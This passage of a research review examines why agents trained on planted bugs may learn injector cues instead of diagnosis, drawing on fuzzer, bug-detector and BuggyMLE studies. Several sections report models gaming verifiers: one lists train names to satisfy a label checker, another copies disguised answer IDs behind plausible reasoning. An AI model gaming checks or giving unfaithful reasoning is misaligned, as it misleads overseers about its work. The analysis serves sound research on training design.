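The calculations suggest that training should favor a shortcut over diagnosis when the shortcut's cue is reliable, easy to find and stable across tasks. Experiments on other kinds of task support all three conditions, though their results differ on how much variety is needed to prevent reliance on the shortcut.

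In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which call for web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for Python. They attached an irrelevant cue, such as a tag resembling a web-index label, to the factual questions only. After training, adding that tag to school mathematics problems raised the share of attempts in which the model searched the web from 0.9% to 40.1%. They also varied the reliability of another cue, a formatting instruction, by changing how often it accompanied a factual question. The model clearly learned to search in response to the cue when this happened at least 80% of the time, but largely did not at 70%. Each setting had only one training run.

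Those percentages do not carry over directly to fault-finding. Half the training questions called for search, so a cue that is right 80% of the time has a likelihood ratio of only 4. The cue in the 400-site example is right only 13% of the time but has a likelihood ratio of 60.

A model can favor a cue that is easy to extract over one that is more reliable. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish how well a feature predicts the answer from how easily a model can extract the feature. They trained small networks on two features, one that predicted the answer 90% of the time and one that predicted it 85% of the time but was 64 times larger in the input. The networks relied on the larger feature more than an ideal classifier would. Geirhos and colleagues relate this tendency to the "principle of least effort", a term from linguistics for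 speakers' habit of saving effort.

Something similar happens in reinforcement learning when the prompt contains the answer. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) disguised the answers to mathematics problems as problem ID numbers. A model trained on these problems learned to copy the ID number, and it failed when the researchers removed or changed that number. Its written reasoning often looked sound. Copying the number is closer to looking up an answer than to spotting a planting artifact, but the result shows that a plausible explanation is poor evidence that an agent has diagnosed a fault.

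A fault's usual location can be a cue too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. A solver that has learned to skip preprocessing scripts could likewise miss a fault in them.

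### When it should not

Varying the cue should weaken the habit. In the coin game, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. But in a maze game, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept heading for the usual corner until the region containing the reward was quite large.

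The tool-use habit was also stubborn, surviving when 20% of the cue's appearances were on the wrong kind of question. One possible reason is that an exception teaches little unless the shortcut loses reward on it. Running past the coin forfeits the reward, whereas a needless web search may cost nothing. By the same reasoning, a decoy comment would do little if the solver could delete the line, see no improvement and try the next one for free. (An injector can also learn to vary its cues if training rewards it for faults that the solver misses, an approach covered below.)

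Another remedy is to reward evidence as well as the result. In the example with eight attempts, suppose a repair backed by evidence still earns 1 and an unsupported repair earns *b*. Experimenting, which succeeds at a rate of 0.4, then has the higher average reward if *b* is below 0.4. Setting *b* too low is also risky. When Bottman and Oblomkov set a very generous reward for exposing a bug, their two code models came to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

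Changing the reward has removed shortcuts in experiments. In *Spurious Tool Use*, a penalty of 0.5 for every tool call that a judging model labelled unnecessary reduced the 39-point effect of the web-index tag to zero without a loss of accuracy. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 40 reasoning tasks with a reward for correct answers alone. On 19 of them, the model's answers came to depend less on the reasoning it wrote beforehand. Adding a reward for that dependence corrected this at the same accuracy. For a fault-finding solver, the evidence should come from recorded runs rather than written reasoning, since Wang and colleagues' model could write convincing reasoning for an answer it had copied.

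Hard-to-read code should also encourage experiments, provided that it still runs easily. In a project with long functions, cryptic names and odd comments everywhere, signs of planting are harder to spot, while running the program takes no more effort. Difficulty alone can instead encourage shortcuts. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) asked models for a rule separating eastbound trains from westbound ones. Some models listed the trains by name instead, which satisfied a checker that looked only at the labels. Of 498 such shortcuts, 458 occurred in the harder half of the difficulty levels.

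### A model that already knows how to diagnose

Training can lead a strong pretrained model to try a shortcut first, even if it still knows how to compare predictions with labels or trace a wrong value to its source. Helff and colleagues call the listing of trains reward hacking, "not a failure of understanding". They found it in models such as GPT-5 that were trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, and not in models without that training. When they trained two copies of one model, the copy rewarded by the label checker developed the habit, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains before testing the rule did not.

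Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) directly observed such a choice between methods in *Select and Improve*. They taught a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles both forwards and backwards, with each method suited to one type of puzzle. Reinforcement learning produced no new method, but it quickly taught the model to match the method to the puzzle. Accuracy on harder puzzles reached at least 95%, while models taught only one method levelled off at about 50% or 60%.

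Selection helped in that case because the better method earned more reward, but it can also favor a worse method. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually settled on the most accurate of the solution formats a model had learned, but in one case it settled on a less accurate format and overall performance fell.

A solver that can match its method to the task might use the cue on planted faults and diagnose organic ones. That would work only if organic projects lacked the cue. If a project has 400 sites and each has a 1% chance of showing the cue, about 98% of organic projects would contain it at least once, so the solver would rely on it in almost all of them. A solver that required two independent cues at the same site, each equally rare, would be misled in only about 4% of organic projects.

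Training on correct answers can also improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports gains even when it counts only answers reached by correct reasoning. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), models built new strategies from simpler skills learned in pretraining. Training on planted faults may therefore teach some diagnostic skill along with the shortcut, but how much of that diagnostic skill transfers has to be measured (covered below for *BuggyMLE*).

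An agent that is better at diagnosis gains less from following the cue. If experiments succeeded 90% of the time instead of 40%, the expected advantage of cue-following in the group of eight would fall from 0.375 to about 0.06. On harder faults, the success rate would drop and the advantage would grow again. With a penalty for each run, following the cue would earn more reward even if every diagnosis succeeded.

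## Fuzzers and bug detectors that did well on planted bugs and badly on real ones

Researchers ran into this problem before they had language-model agents to train. Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, compared how well automatic tools found planted and real bugs. One tested fuzzers, which search for inputs that crash a program. The other trained neural networks to spot small mistakes in Python functions. Both kinds of tool did far worse on real bugs, but planting artifacts explain only part of the difference.

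### How LAVA plants a bug

A fuzzer runs a program repeatedly on altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Most fuzzers also track which code each input reaches. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further to reach code deeper in the program.

Anyone comparing fuzzers needs programs with many known bugs. Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016), in *LAVA*, described a system that plants such bugs in C programs automatically. It runs the program once on an ordinary input and traces where every byte of that input goes. It looks for bytes that the program reads but hardly uses, such as an idle field in a file header. It then picks a later point in the same run where a wrong value could make the program write outside its own memory, and adds code that links the two:

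```
memcpy(d, s, n+c);                          // original line
memcpy(d + (b == 0x6c617661)*b, s, n+c);    // with the planted bug
```

The function `memcpy` copies bytes to the memory address `d`, and `b` holds four of the unused input bytes. On almost every input the comparison is false and counts as 0, so the copy goes to the right place. When `b` equals the constant, which spells "lava" in ASCII, the comparison counts as 1, and the program crashes trying to write about 1.8 billion bytes away from the right address. LAVA also supplies an input that triggers the crash, which proves that the bug is real.

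LAVA-M, the best-known set of planted bugs, has 2,265 bugs in four small Unix programs. They seemed hard to find at first. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues ran two bug-finding tools for five hours on each program, and together the tools found 41 bugs.

### Two tricks that suit the trigger

A fuzzer that guesses four bytes at random has a one in 2³² (about 4.3 billion) chance of matching the constant, but two simple techniques avoid the need to guess.

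One is a *dictionary*, a list of values that the fuzzer pastes into its inputs. The compiled program must contain the constant for the comparison to work, so a short script can extract every constant and put it in the dictionary. The other is *comparison splitting*, which replaces the four-byte comparison with four one-byte comparisons. Each correct byte now leads to new code, so the fuzzer keeps that input and moves on to the next byte. At the right position in the file, it has to try at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 values.

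Dolan-Gavitt, one of LAVA's creators, tried both in *Of Bugs and Baselines* (2018). With a dictionary, AFL, a widely used free fuzzer, found nearly all the planted bugs in three of the four LAVA-M programs. The fourth program, `who`, contains 2,136 of the bugs, and simple tricks found 1,731 of them (81%) in 24 hours. Only one of the more sophisticated published tools did better than AFL with a dictionary. Dolan-Gavitt suspected that this had more to do with weaknesses in the bug set than with the tools.

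The constant is a planting artifact. Crashes in ordinary software usually depend on a value the program computes from several parts of the input, such as a length that exceeds the space set aside for it, and seldom on one arbitrary number. Both techniques are still legitimate. Many file formats begin with fixed markers, and a dictionary helps a fuzzer get past them in real programs too. But the artifact made the techniques look far more powerful than they would be on organic bugs.

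The fuzzers were not trained on the benchmark, but their developers could learn from it by keeping whatever changes raised the score. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and warned that a fixed set of test programs would encourage methods that work mainly on that set. They proposed changing part of the set frequently, and leaned towards using real programs with known bugs. They also pointed out that if the same automatic method planted all the bugs, a tool could adapt to that method even when the test programs were new.

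### Eighty years of processor time

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) made the large comparison that had been missing. The team, which included several of LAVA's creators, ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs for 733,000 processor-hours, or more than 80 processor-years. Four of the programs came from LAVA-M and the other 16 from Rode0day, a recurring bug-finding competition whose organisers planted most of the bugs with newer versions of LAVA. Each run lasted between 24 hours and 28 days.

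In 24-hour runs on the competition programs, AFL found 15 of 861 planted bugs without a dictionary and 655 with one. QSYM, the most successful fuzzer overall, also uses symbolic execution, which works out the conditions an input must meet to reach a piece of code and solves them as equations. Together, the eight fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in the competition programs.

Three of those programs also contained already publicly reported organic bugs, at least 50 in all. The fuzzers found none of them.

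| Program | Planted bugs found | Known organic bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| `file`, which identifies file types | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite, a database | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump, which analyses network traffic | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |

This contrast is not a fair measure of how much harder organic bugs are to find, because Bundt and colleagues found several causes of the zeros that had nothing to do with planting. Most of the organic bugs corrupt memory without crashing the program, so a fuzzer notices them only if the program includes AddressSanitizer, a checker that stops it at the first improper access. The researchers had left the checker out because LAVA's bugs crash without it. In tcpdump, all 17 bugs with a known triggering input required command-line options that the experiment did not use, so no fuzzer could have reached them.

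The organic bugs in `file` had also gone undetected through years of continuous fuzzing by Google's OSS-Fuzz service, and developers had presumably fixed the easy bugs long before. The planted bugs had never been through such a search. Later, much improved versions of two of the fuzzers found three of the four organic bugs, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run.

### Close to the main path

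The locations of the bugs provide better evidence. Bundt and colleagues defined a program's *main path* as the jumps between blocks of code that fuzzers typically discovered within an hour. In the three programs with known organic bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were on that path or one jump away from it, including all of those in `file`. But to reach two of the organic bugs in `file`, a fuzzer had to pass through at least two functions that were entirely off the main path.

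LAVA causes this clustering by planting bugs only along the path of a recorded run. This guarantees that some input can trigger each bug, but it keeps the bugs near code that is easy to reach. For one competition program, a JPEG decoder, the organisers instead used a LAVA mode that plants bugs at the edge of the code that known inputs reach, without supplying a triggering input. The fuzzers found one of the 97 bugs, and some of the rest may be impossible to trigger.

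Planted bugs are easier for a fuzzer to reach because they cluster near the main path, which it explores first anyway. The fuzzer does not exploit this clustering, but a trained solver could, by learning that faults are never far from commonly executed code, as with the site-selection habits described earlier.

### What happened when the triggers became harder

In the newer version of LAVA, some bugs depend on three separate values from the input, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a constant *C*. One such bug, in tcpdump, crashes the program when

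*x* × *y* − *z* = *C*

The designers intended the fuzzer to find three values that fit together, but several fuzzers found a shortcut. If *y* is 1 and *z* is 0, the condition becomes *x* = *C*, which is the original LAVA trigger. AFL's dictionary contained *C*, and Bundt and colleagues think this is probably how AFL found the bug, though it took about three days. Angora, a fuzzer that tracks how input bytes flow through the program, typically took about 100 seconds.

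Harder triggers slowed the fuzzers down overall. The median time to find a bug was about 60 seconds in the easier LAVA-M programs, 240 seconds in the easier competition programs and three hours in the harder ones, which is still well within an ordinary fuzzing run. The equation is a useful warning for developers trying to remove an artifact, because a more complicated sign of planting can have a simple special case.

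Bundt and colleagues call the mismatch between planted and organic bugs a "realism gap." It includes obviously machine-generated variable names and data flows that do not fit the surrounding code, and it allows a tool to improve on the benchmark without improving on real software. They recommend dropping LAVA-M and the easier competition programs from future comparisons, but they would keep planting bugs because no other method supplies so many known bugs with so little effort. They propose modelling the triggers on those of organic bugs, spreading the bugs more evenly through the program, and making sure that fuzzers cannot trigger them with dictionaries or comparison splitting.

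### A detector trained on planted bugs

The fuzzing study cannot show what a model learns from planted bugs, because it didn't involve training one. In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) used planted bugs to train CuBERT, a language model already trained on source code, to judge whether a Python function contains a *variable misuse*, where the programmer wrote the name of one variable but needed another.

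Half the functions in the training set were clean, and the other half had a planted misuse, made by replacing a variable at random with another one available at that point. An example from He and colleagues shows how this differs from a real mistake. In a loop that adds up the entries of a table with `sum += A[i][j]`, a programmer might write `A[i][i]` by accident, but a random replacement can produce `A[i][sum]`, which uses the running total as a column number.

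The detector was tested on three sets of functions, each differing from the previous one in a single respect. The first had 336 clean functions and 336 with planted bugs. The second had the same clean functions, but the planted bugs were replaced with 336 real ones taken from bug fixes in public projects. The third kept the real bugs and raised the number of clean functions to 61,539, so that about 0.5% of the functions were buggy, as in the projects themselves.

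*Recall* is the share of buggy functions that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged functions that are buggy. The function counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

| Test set | Bugs found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 planted bugs, 336 clean functions | 306 | about 18 | 91% | 94% |
| 336 real bugs, the same 336 clean functions | 119 | about 18 | 35% | 87% |
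| 336 real bugs, 61,539 clean functions | 119 | about 3,350 | 35% | 3% |

### How rarity alone brings precision down to 3%

The detector's precision fell from 94% to 3% mostly because the largest test set had far more clean code. The detector had raised false alarms on about 18 of 336 clean functions, a *false-positive rate* of 5.4%. The rate was the same in the largest test set, but there it meant about 3,350 false alarms on 61,539 clean functions, which far outnumbered the 119 bugs the detector found.

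If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *q* the share of functions that are buggy, then

precision = *r* × *q* / (*r* × *q* + *f* × (1 − *q*))

With *r* = 0.35, *f* = 0.054 and *q* = 0.0054, this gives a precision of 3.4%. If the detector had found real bugs as well as planted ones, with a recall of 91%, its precision would still have been only about 8%. For half its warnings to be correct at a recall of 35%, it would have needed a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, or a false alarm on one clean function in 500. The smaller drop in precision, from 94% to 87%, follows from the fall in recall, because the detector found fewer bugs while raising the same number of false alarms.

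The same calculation applies to current language models. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 of them check hardware designs written in Verilog, half correct and half buggy. One of the two best, Claude Haiku 5.5, missed 3.5% of the buggy designs and rejected 1.8% of the correct ones. If only 0.5% of designs had a bug, about one in five of the designs it rejected would be buggy.

### What the fall in recall means

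Only the fall in recall, from 91% to 35%, is relevant to the mismatch between planted and real bugs. Both tests used the same clean functions, so the bugs must have caused the fall.

That still leaves more than one explanation. The detector may have learned to detect variables that are wildly out of place, which random replacement produces much more often than programmers do. This would be a mild shortcut, because a variable that makes no sense in its context really is a bug. Alternatively, real misuses may be harder for any reader to spot, whatever the detector had learned. He and colleagues did not test which features the detector relied on, so their result is compatible with both explanations.

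Mahmud's study suggests that a difference in difficulty alone can make models do better on planted bugs than on accidental ones. For 42 of its hardware designs, the study included both a planted bug, made by changing a single operator or similar element, and an accidental bug made by a code-writing model. The 12 reviewing models missed 9 of 504 planted bugs and 28 of 504 accidental ones, while rejecting the correct versions about equally often (21% and 22%). Mahmud had not trained the models on either kind of bug. Mahmud thinks the gap probably arises because a planted change stands out in one place, whereas a code-writing model embeds its mistake in code written to look right.

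### Planted bugs first, real bugs second

He and colleagues wanted a detector that worked at realistic bug rates, but they had too few real bugs to train one from scratch. They instead trained it in two phases, first on about 147,000 planted misuses and as many clean functions, then on 626 real misuses among roughly 119,000 clean functions. They drew the training and test functions from different projects, so the detector could not benefit from knowing a particular code base.

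To find out which part of the training recipe mattered, they also trained other detectors, changing one part of the recipe for each. They tested all of them on the largest test set, which contained 336 real bugs.

| Training | Bugs found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs only | 119 | about 3,350 | 35.4% | 3.4% |
| Real bugs only, among many clean functions | 0 | 0 | 0% | – |
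| Both sets mixed together | 81 | about 1,350 | 24.1% | 5.7% |
| Planted bugs, then planted bugs among many clean functions | 21 | 38 | 6.3% | 35.6% |
| Planted bugs, then real bugs among many clean functions | 46 | 25 | 13.7% | 64.8% |

The last two rows separate the effect of making bugs rare from the effect of using real ones. Both detectors were trained on mostly clean code in the second phase, which removed most of the false alarms. The detector trained on planted bugs in that phase found 21 real bugs and raised 38 false alarms, while the one trained on a few hundred real bugs found 46 and raised 25.

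With this improvement, the detector also found fewer bugs. The original found 119 of the 336, and the final two-phase version found 46. Part of the drop is because the final version raises warnings less readily. *Average precision* accounts for this by summarising precision over every possible warning threshold. It rose from about 5 to 21 on a scale of 100, so the two-phase detector was better at telling buggy functions from clean ones.

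The detector still needed planted bugs. When trained on real bugs alone, it classified every function as bug-free. Training on a mix of the two sets also failed, apparently because the planted bugs outnumbered the real ones by more than 200 to 1.

Results varied with the kind of bug. For wrong operators, such as `<` in place of `<=`, two-phase training reached 52% precision and 44% recall, compared with 10% and 49% for training on planted bugs alone. Training on real bugs alone also worked fairly well for these bugs, with 48% precision and 26% recall. For swapped function arguments, the second phase raised precision from 1% to 74% but lowered recall from 40% to 6%, and it did not clearly improve average precision. The second phase also made detectors more precise when their planted bugs came from BugLab, which learns where to plant them (covered below).

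He and colleagues then ran their detectors on the latest versions of public projects and examined 100 warnings of each kind by hand. Of the variable-misuse warnings, 50 were bugs, 10 pointed to poor code such as unused variables, and 40 were wrong, roughly in line with the test set. Of the wrong-operator warnings, only 6 were bugs and 80 concerned coding style. The most common warning was for comparing a value with Python's `None` using `==` instead of the conventional `is`. The detector had learned this from the real corrections, many of which made exactly that change. A model can therefore learn patterns peculiar to a set of real bugs as readily as it learns those of an injector.

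Richter and Wehrheim (2022) independently reached a similar result in *Can we learn from developer mistakes?* They first trained a model on planted one-word bugs, with up to 100 variants of each piece of code, and then on real corrections from a collection of about 33,000. In a test with more than 2,000 real bugs, the second step nearly doubled the number the model located. Training on even a small share of the corrections helped.

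More planted bugs are not always better. *RXSynth* (2026), which describes a set of planted Java bugs, cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a small selection of planted bugs resembling real ones worked better than a larger unfiltered set. In another of their experiments, training on the full planted set first could make the final detector worse.

Two-phase training could be adapted to research agents by training them first on planted faults, then on a smaller number of organic faults together with many sound projects. The evidence for two-phase training comes from detectors that read one function and give one answer, and an agent that runs experiments over many steps might respond differently.

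### Three causes of poor transfer

In the two studies, tools did well on planted faults and badly on real ones for at least two reasons other than planting artifacts, and each needs a different fix.

| Cause | Example | How to test for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting artifacts | LAVA's constants, which a dictionary supplies | Remove the sign but keep the fault, or put the sign on a sham edit | Remove or vary the sign |
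| Missing fault types | LAVA plants memory errors but no errors of logic | Compare planted and organic faults of the same type | Plant more types, or add organic faults |
| Base rates | 5.4% false alarms, harmless in a balanced test and ruinous in real projects | Measure false alarms on sound projects | Train on many sound projects and require stronger evidence before a warning |

Planted bugs can lack some types of fault even when the injector hides its work well. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues did not expect their injector, LAVA, ever to plant logic errors or cryptographic flaws, because these do not come from a stray input value reaching the wrong place. *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that making small changes throughout a program produces a wider range of bugs than EvilCoder, another automatic injector. Unlike LAVA, however, this method does not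 guarantee that some input triggers each bug. Collections of organic bugs have gaps too. The same paper gives a hypothetical example in which a simple fuzzer is run on a program that reads JSON files. The fuzzer finds many crashes in the code that parses the files and few in the logic behind it, so a test built from those crashes would favour other fuzzers that are good at breaking parsers.

Base rates are decisive when an agent monitors hundreds of experiments, a few of which have gone wrong, but they matter less when it knows its project is broken and only has to find the fault. A test made up entirely of broken projects cannot measure the agent's false-alarm rate.

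A developer can often separate the causes by sorting the results by fault type. Suppose a solver repairs 80% of planted faults and 40% of organic ones, and half the organic faults are of types the injector never plants. If the solver repairs 70% of the organic faults of familiar types and 10% of the rest, the unfamiliar types account for 30 points of the 40-point gap. Disguising the injector's style would close at most the other 10 points. It might close none of them, since organic faults of a familiar type can also be harder to diagnose. To find out, the developer would have to remove the signs from the planted faults and see whether the 80% repair rate falls.

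## A model trained on planted bugs in machine-learning code

*BuggyMLE* is the closest current case of the problem. Wu and colleagues trained a small language model to repair machine-learning projects with planted faults, then tested it on new planted faults and on real software problems. It improved on both, but far more on the planted faults. They did not test whether the model had learned to recognise signs of their fault injector, although their appendices contain relevant evidence.

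### How the faults and the answer key are made

The injector must meet a quota for the number of files, lines and *hunks* (unbroken blocks of changed lines) it alters. A larger quota makes the task harder. Scripts then apply the damage thresholds described earlier. If the clean version has an accuracy of 0.90, with a standard deviation of 0.005 between runs, the altered version must crash or score below 0.885, which is three standard deviations below the clean score. If nobody has measured the variation, the threshold is instead a 10% drop, to below 0.81. A fault that lowers accuracy by five points would therefore meet the first threshold but not the second.

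After a failed check, the injector receives an explanation and tries again, up to five times. This may encourage crude faults, because the easiest response to "too little damage" is a more destructive edit.

Wu and colleagues call the procedure that writes the answer key the *oracle*. Its first pass undoes edits until the score recovers, starting with those likely to do the most damage. Its second pass tests each edit alone. The oracle needs both passes because edits can interact.

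Suppose the injector halves the learning rate and doubles the length of training. Each change might lower the score by itself, while the two together cancel out. The first pass could stop with both still in place, and only the second would expose them. Two edits that lower the score only in combination would look harmless in the second pass, but undoing them in the first pass would restore the score.

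Edits that do no damage are called *decoys*. The benchmark began with 364 edits in 22 projects, of which 97 (27%) made no material difference to the test score. Wu and colleagues removed nearly all of these from the versions with one, five and ten faults. They also discarded ineffective edits when they prepared the reinforcement-learning tasks. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the solver saw few harmless edits in the injector's style during that training, so an edit that looked like the injector's work was almost always a fault.

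Checking each fault matters because a project can score well with some faults still in it. On projects with ten faults, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 restored the test score in 64% of tasks but fixed every fault in only 14%. In the other tasks where it restored the score, it made up for the remaining faults by improving the model elsewhere. Grading each fault prevents such workarounds from counting as repairs. It also favours a solver that can pick out the injector's edits over one that builds a better model.

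### Training from easy faults to hard ones

The solver was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning on successful repairs, it went through three stages of reinforcement learning on the same 40 repositories.

| Stage | Hunks per project | Training steps | Turn limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1–5 | 144 | 40 |
| Medium | 10–12 | 100 | 40 |
| Hard | 30–34 | 72 | 80, later 60 |

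Each stage used one faulty version of each repository, or 120 versions in all. In each training step, the solver made eight attempts at each of ten versions. In total, it made about 288 attempts at each easy version. Learning how the injector tends to plant faults would help the solver on the benchmark, but memorising these particular faults would not, because the benchmark uses other repositories.

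The reward described earlier, half for the recovered score and half for the share of faults fixed, applied only to the medium and hard stages. In the easy stage, an attempt that recovered at least 99% of the clean score earned between 0.2 and 1, depending on *p*, the share of the lost score it had won back. Any other working attempt earned

reward = 0.5 × *p* + 0.45 × *c* + 0.08 × *f*

with a floor of −0.3 and a ceiling of 0.8. Here *c* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the files have moved towards the clean version, while *f* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the solver's edits overlap with the places the injector changed.

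Suppose two attempts recover none of the lost score. One edits unrelated code, with *c* and *f* both 0, and earns nothing. The other edits the injector's lines and partly restores them, with *c* = 0.4 and *f* = 1, and earns 0.26. The second attempt earns that reward whether the solver had evidence against those lines or only thought they looked planted. This formula cannot fully explain any shortcut, however, because the later stages did not use it.

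The solver also had more information than a researcher usually does. Its instructions included the clean project's score and, in training, the output of a failed run. An attempt that changed nothing received a penalty. The solver could therefore assume that something was broken, and could compare its score with the clean project's to judge whether it had finished.

### Repairs before and after training

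Wu and colleagues compared the full training with three partial versions. One stopped after supervised fine-tuning, one used only easy faults throughout, and one used only hard faults throughout. SWE-bench Lite, in the last column, consists of 300 organic problems from public software projects.

| Version of the 9B model | Full repair, one fault | Full repair, ten faults | Single faults fixed, ten-fault projects | SWE-bench Lite |
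|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.6% | 0% | 15.0% | 24.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Easy faults only | 50.0% | 0% | 36.8% | 17.0% |
| Hard faults only | 22.7% | 9.1% | 66.8% | 22.0% |
| All difficulties | 72.7% | 18.2% | 80.9% | 33.0% |

The full-repair figures come from one attempt at each of 22 projects. With one fault per project, the model went from 3 full repairs to 16. With ten, it went from none to 4, one more than Claude Opus 5.5. That lead is too small to mean much, but the share of individual faults fixed rose from 15% to 81% across about 220 faults, which is clearly not due to chance.

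Some of the differences between training courses come from when the solver stops. The model trained only on easy faults ended 17 of its 22 attempts at ten-fault projects by sending a reply with no command. The model trained only on hard faults ran out of time on 12 of the 22 single-fault projects, although it fixed 59% of those faults.

The result on SWE-bench Lite is the best evidence that the training taught something general. Full training raised the number of problems solved from 73 to 99, and recognising the injector could not have helped, because no bugs had been planted in those projects. More reliable use of tools does not seem enough to explain the gain. The share of the model's commands that worked rose from 75.5% to 98.8%, but the version trained only on hard faults reached 99.2% and still solved fewer problems than the untrained model. *CyberForge* (Sriram and Manocha, 2026) planted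 1,034 security flaws in C and C++ projects and trained agents on them. Those agents also improved on a separate test set that included other programming languages.

The gain on SWE-bench Lite does not settle how the model finds planted faults, because a solver can gain general skill and still take a shortcut where one is available. SWE-bench Lite also differs from a research agent's work in that its problems come with a written description and are in general software. Wu and colleagues did not test the model on organic faults in machine-learning experiments, but they had it write machine-learning projects from scratch in three settings and found no significant change in quality. On 34 longer problems from DeepSWE, the model solved none before or after training, although the share of required tests that passed rose from 3.3% to 12.2%.

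### Recognising the injector, or ordinary skill

Four facts about the faults and the trained model could mean that it learned to recognise the injector. Each also has an innocent explanation.

**Comments that defend the fault.** In the text-processing projects, nearly half of the injector's edits came with a comment justifying the change. If the original code has few such comments, a solver could learn to search for them, like the second agent in the label example.

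But comments also help an honest reader. Vitale and Scalabrino (2026), in *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing*, found that models fixed bugs up to three times as accurately when the code had comments in both training and testing. Comments explaining how a method works helped most. Even a false justification can help because it gives the solver a claim to check, as the label example showed.

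Some planted faults are ones that nobody would make by accident. In a project that detects insults in online comments, the injector added random noise to the final predictions. The validation score did not change, because the noise entered only when the program wrote its submission file. The untrained model spent 43 turns on the project, adjusted a setting in the text processing and never opened the file with the fault. The trained model removed the noise by turn 6 and finished in 12 turns. It also made an unnecessary but harmless change to how the program scaled its gradients.

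The trained model may have learned that this injector tends to damage the final output. Across the benchmark, it fixed 83% of the faults in output code, while the untrained model fixed 4%. But the gain could also come from checking every step up to the submitted file, which is good practice, particularly when the validation score looks normal. Claude Opus 5.5 fixed 76% of the same faults without this training, so a capable model can reach a high rate without practising on these tasks, but that doesn't show how the small trained model did.

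Repair rates were low on realistic faults. Another model, Claude Opus 5, rated each fault from 1 to 5 by how plausibly a competent engineer could have made it by mistake.

| Rating | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open sabotage | Code that relies on an invented fact about the dataset |
| 2–3 | A real technique in the wrong place | Rounding predictions when the score depends on their ranking |
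| 4–5 | An honest oversight | Switching the model to training mode once, before the loop, so that it stays in evaluation mode after the first validation |

The average rating was 3.4. As a check, one machine-learning practitioner rated 30 of the faults without seeing the model's scores and judged 27 of them plausible in a real project. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 73% to 98%.

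All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined fault by fault had the most trouble with realistic faults. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, completely removed 16% of the faults rated 4 or 5 for realism and 27–28% of the others. Models may do worse on realistic faults because they find planted faults by their oddness, and realistic faults look less odd. But realistic faults are also harder to diagnose. Many are poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples, that break no programming rule and hurt performance only on a particular dataset. The pattern also appears in models that had no training on these faults, so such training cannot be its only cause. If the gap between realistic and crude faults widened during training, that would be stronger evidence that the model was learning to look for oddness.

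Even if every planted fault is plausible, the collection can be unrepresentative. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trace errors in data processing, compared the types of planted faults with those of ten organic incidents. On a scale from 0 (identical mixes) to 1 (no overlap), the difference was 1. Almost all the organic incidents were logic mistakes that produced no error message. Three untrained models nevertheless ranked in the same order on both sets.

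**Shorter attempts late in training.** At the start of the hard stage, the solver averaged 67 turns per attempt, and 42% of attempts reached the 80-turn limit. Wu and colleagues then lowered the limit to 60 to save memory. Over the next ten steps, 81% of attempts reached the new limit and the reward dipped. By the end of the run, attempts averaged 45 turns and only 19% reached the limit. During the hard stage, the score on held-out faults rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the version they selected.

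The lower limit may have led the model to search for familiar signs instead of running experiments. It did write far fewer throwaway test scripts after reinforcement learning. It could also have become quicker by reading the code better and wasting fewer turns on badly formed commands.

In two of the published records, the model seems to have found the faults by both reading the code and running it. One project, which identifies authors from their writing, had ten planted faults. The model read every module, then fixed seven faults across eight files in a single turn. One reason it gave was that cutting texts to 120 characters destroyed most of the information, which concerns the program's behaviour rather than its style. It then ran the project, saw that the score was still below the clean version's, and used the gap to find the last three faults. In a project with five faults, it reversed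 four at once and found the fifth because the validation score was no better than chance. Wu and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations, and a model's written reasons are weak evidence of how it reached its answer, but in the later steps the model did respond to measured results.

Current models can also easily fix several faults after only reading the code. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 single-line faults in short programs and asked agents to name the faulty line without running anything. Agents based on three current models succeeded 98.2% to 99.9% of the time. Renaming variables or adding useless code and comments, such as a warning not to modify a line, hardly affected accuracy. This shows that agents can locate planted faults quickly without depending on names or comments. The result may not extend to whole machine-learning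 projects, because these programs were typically under 20 lines long and came with exact descriptions.

### New repositories, but perhaps the same injector

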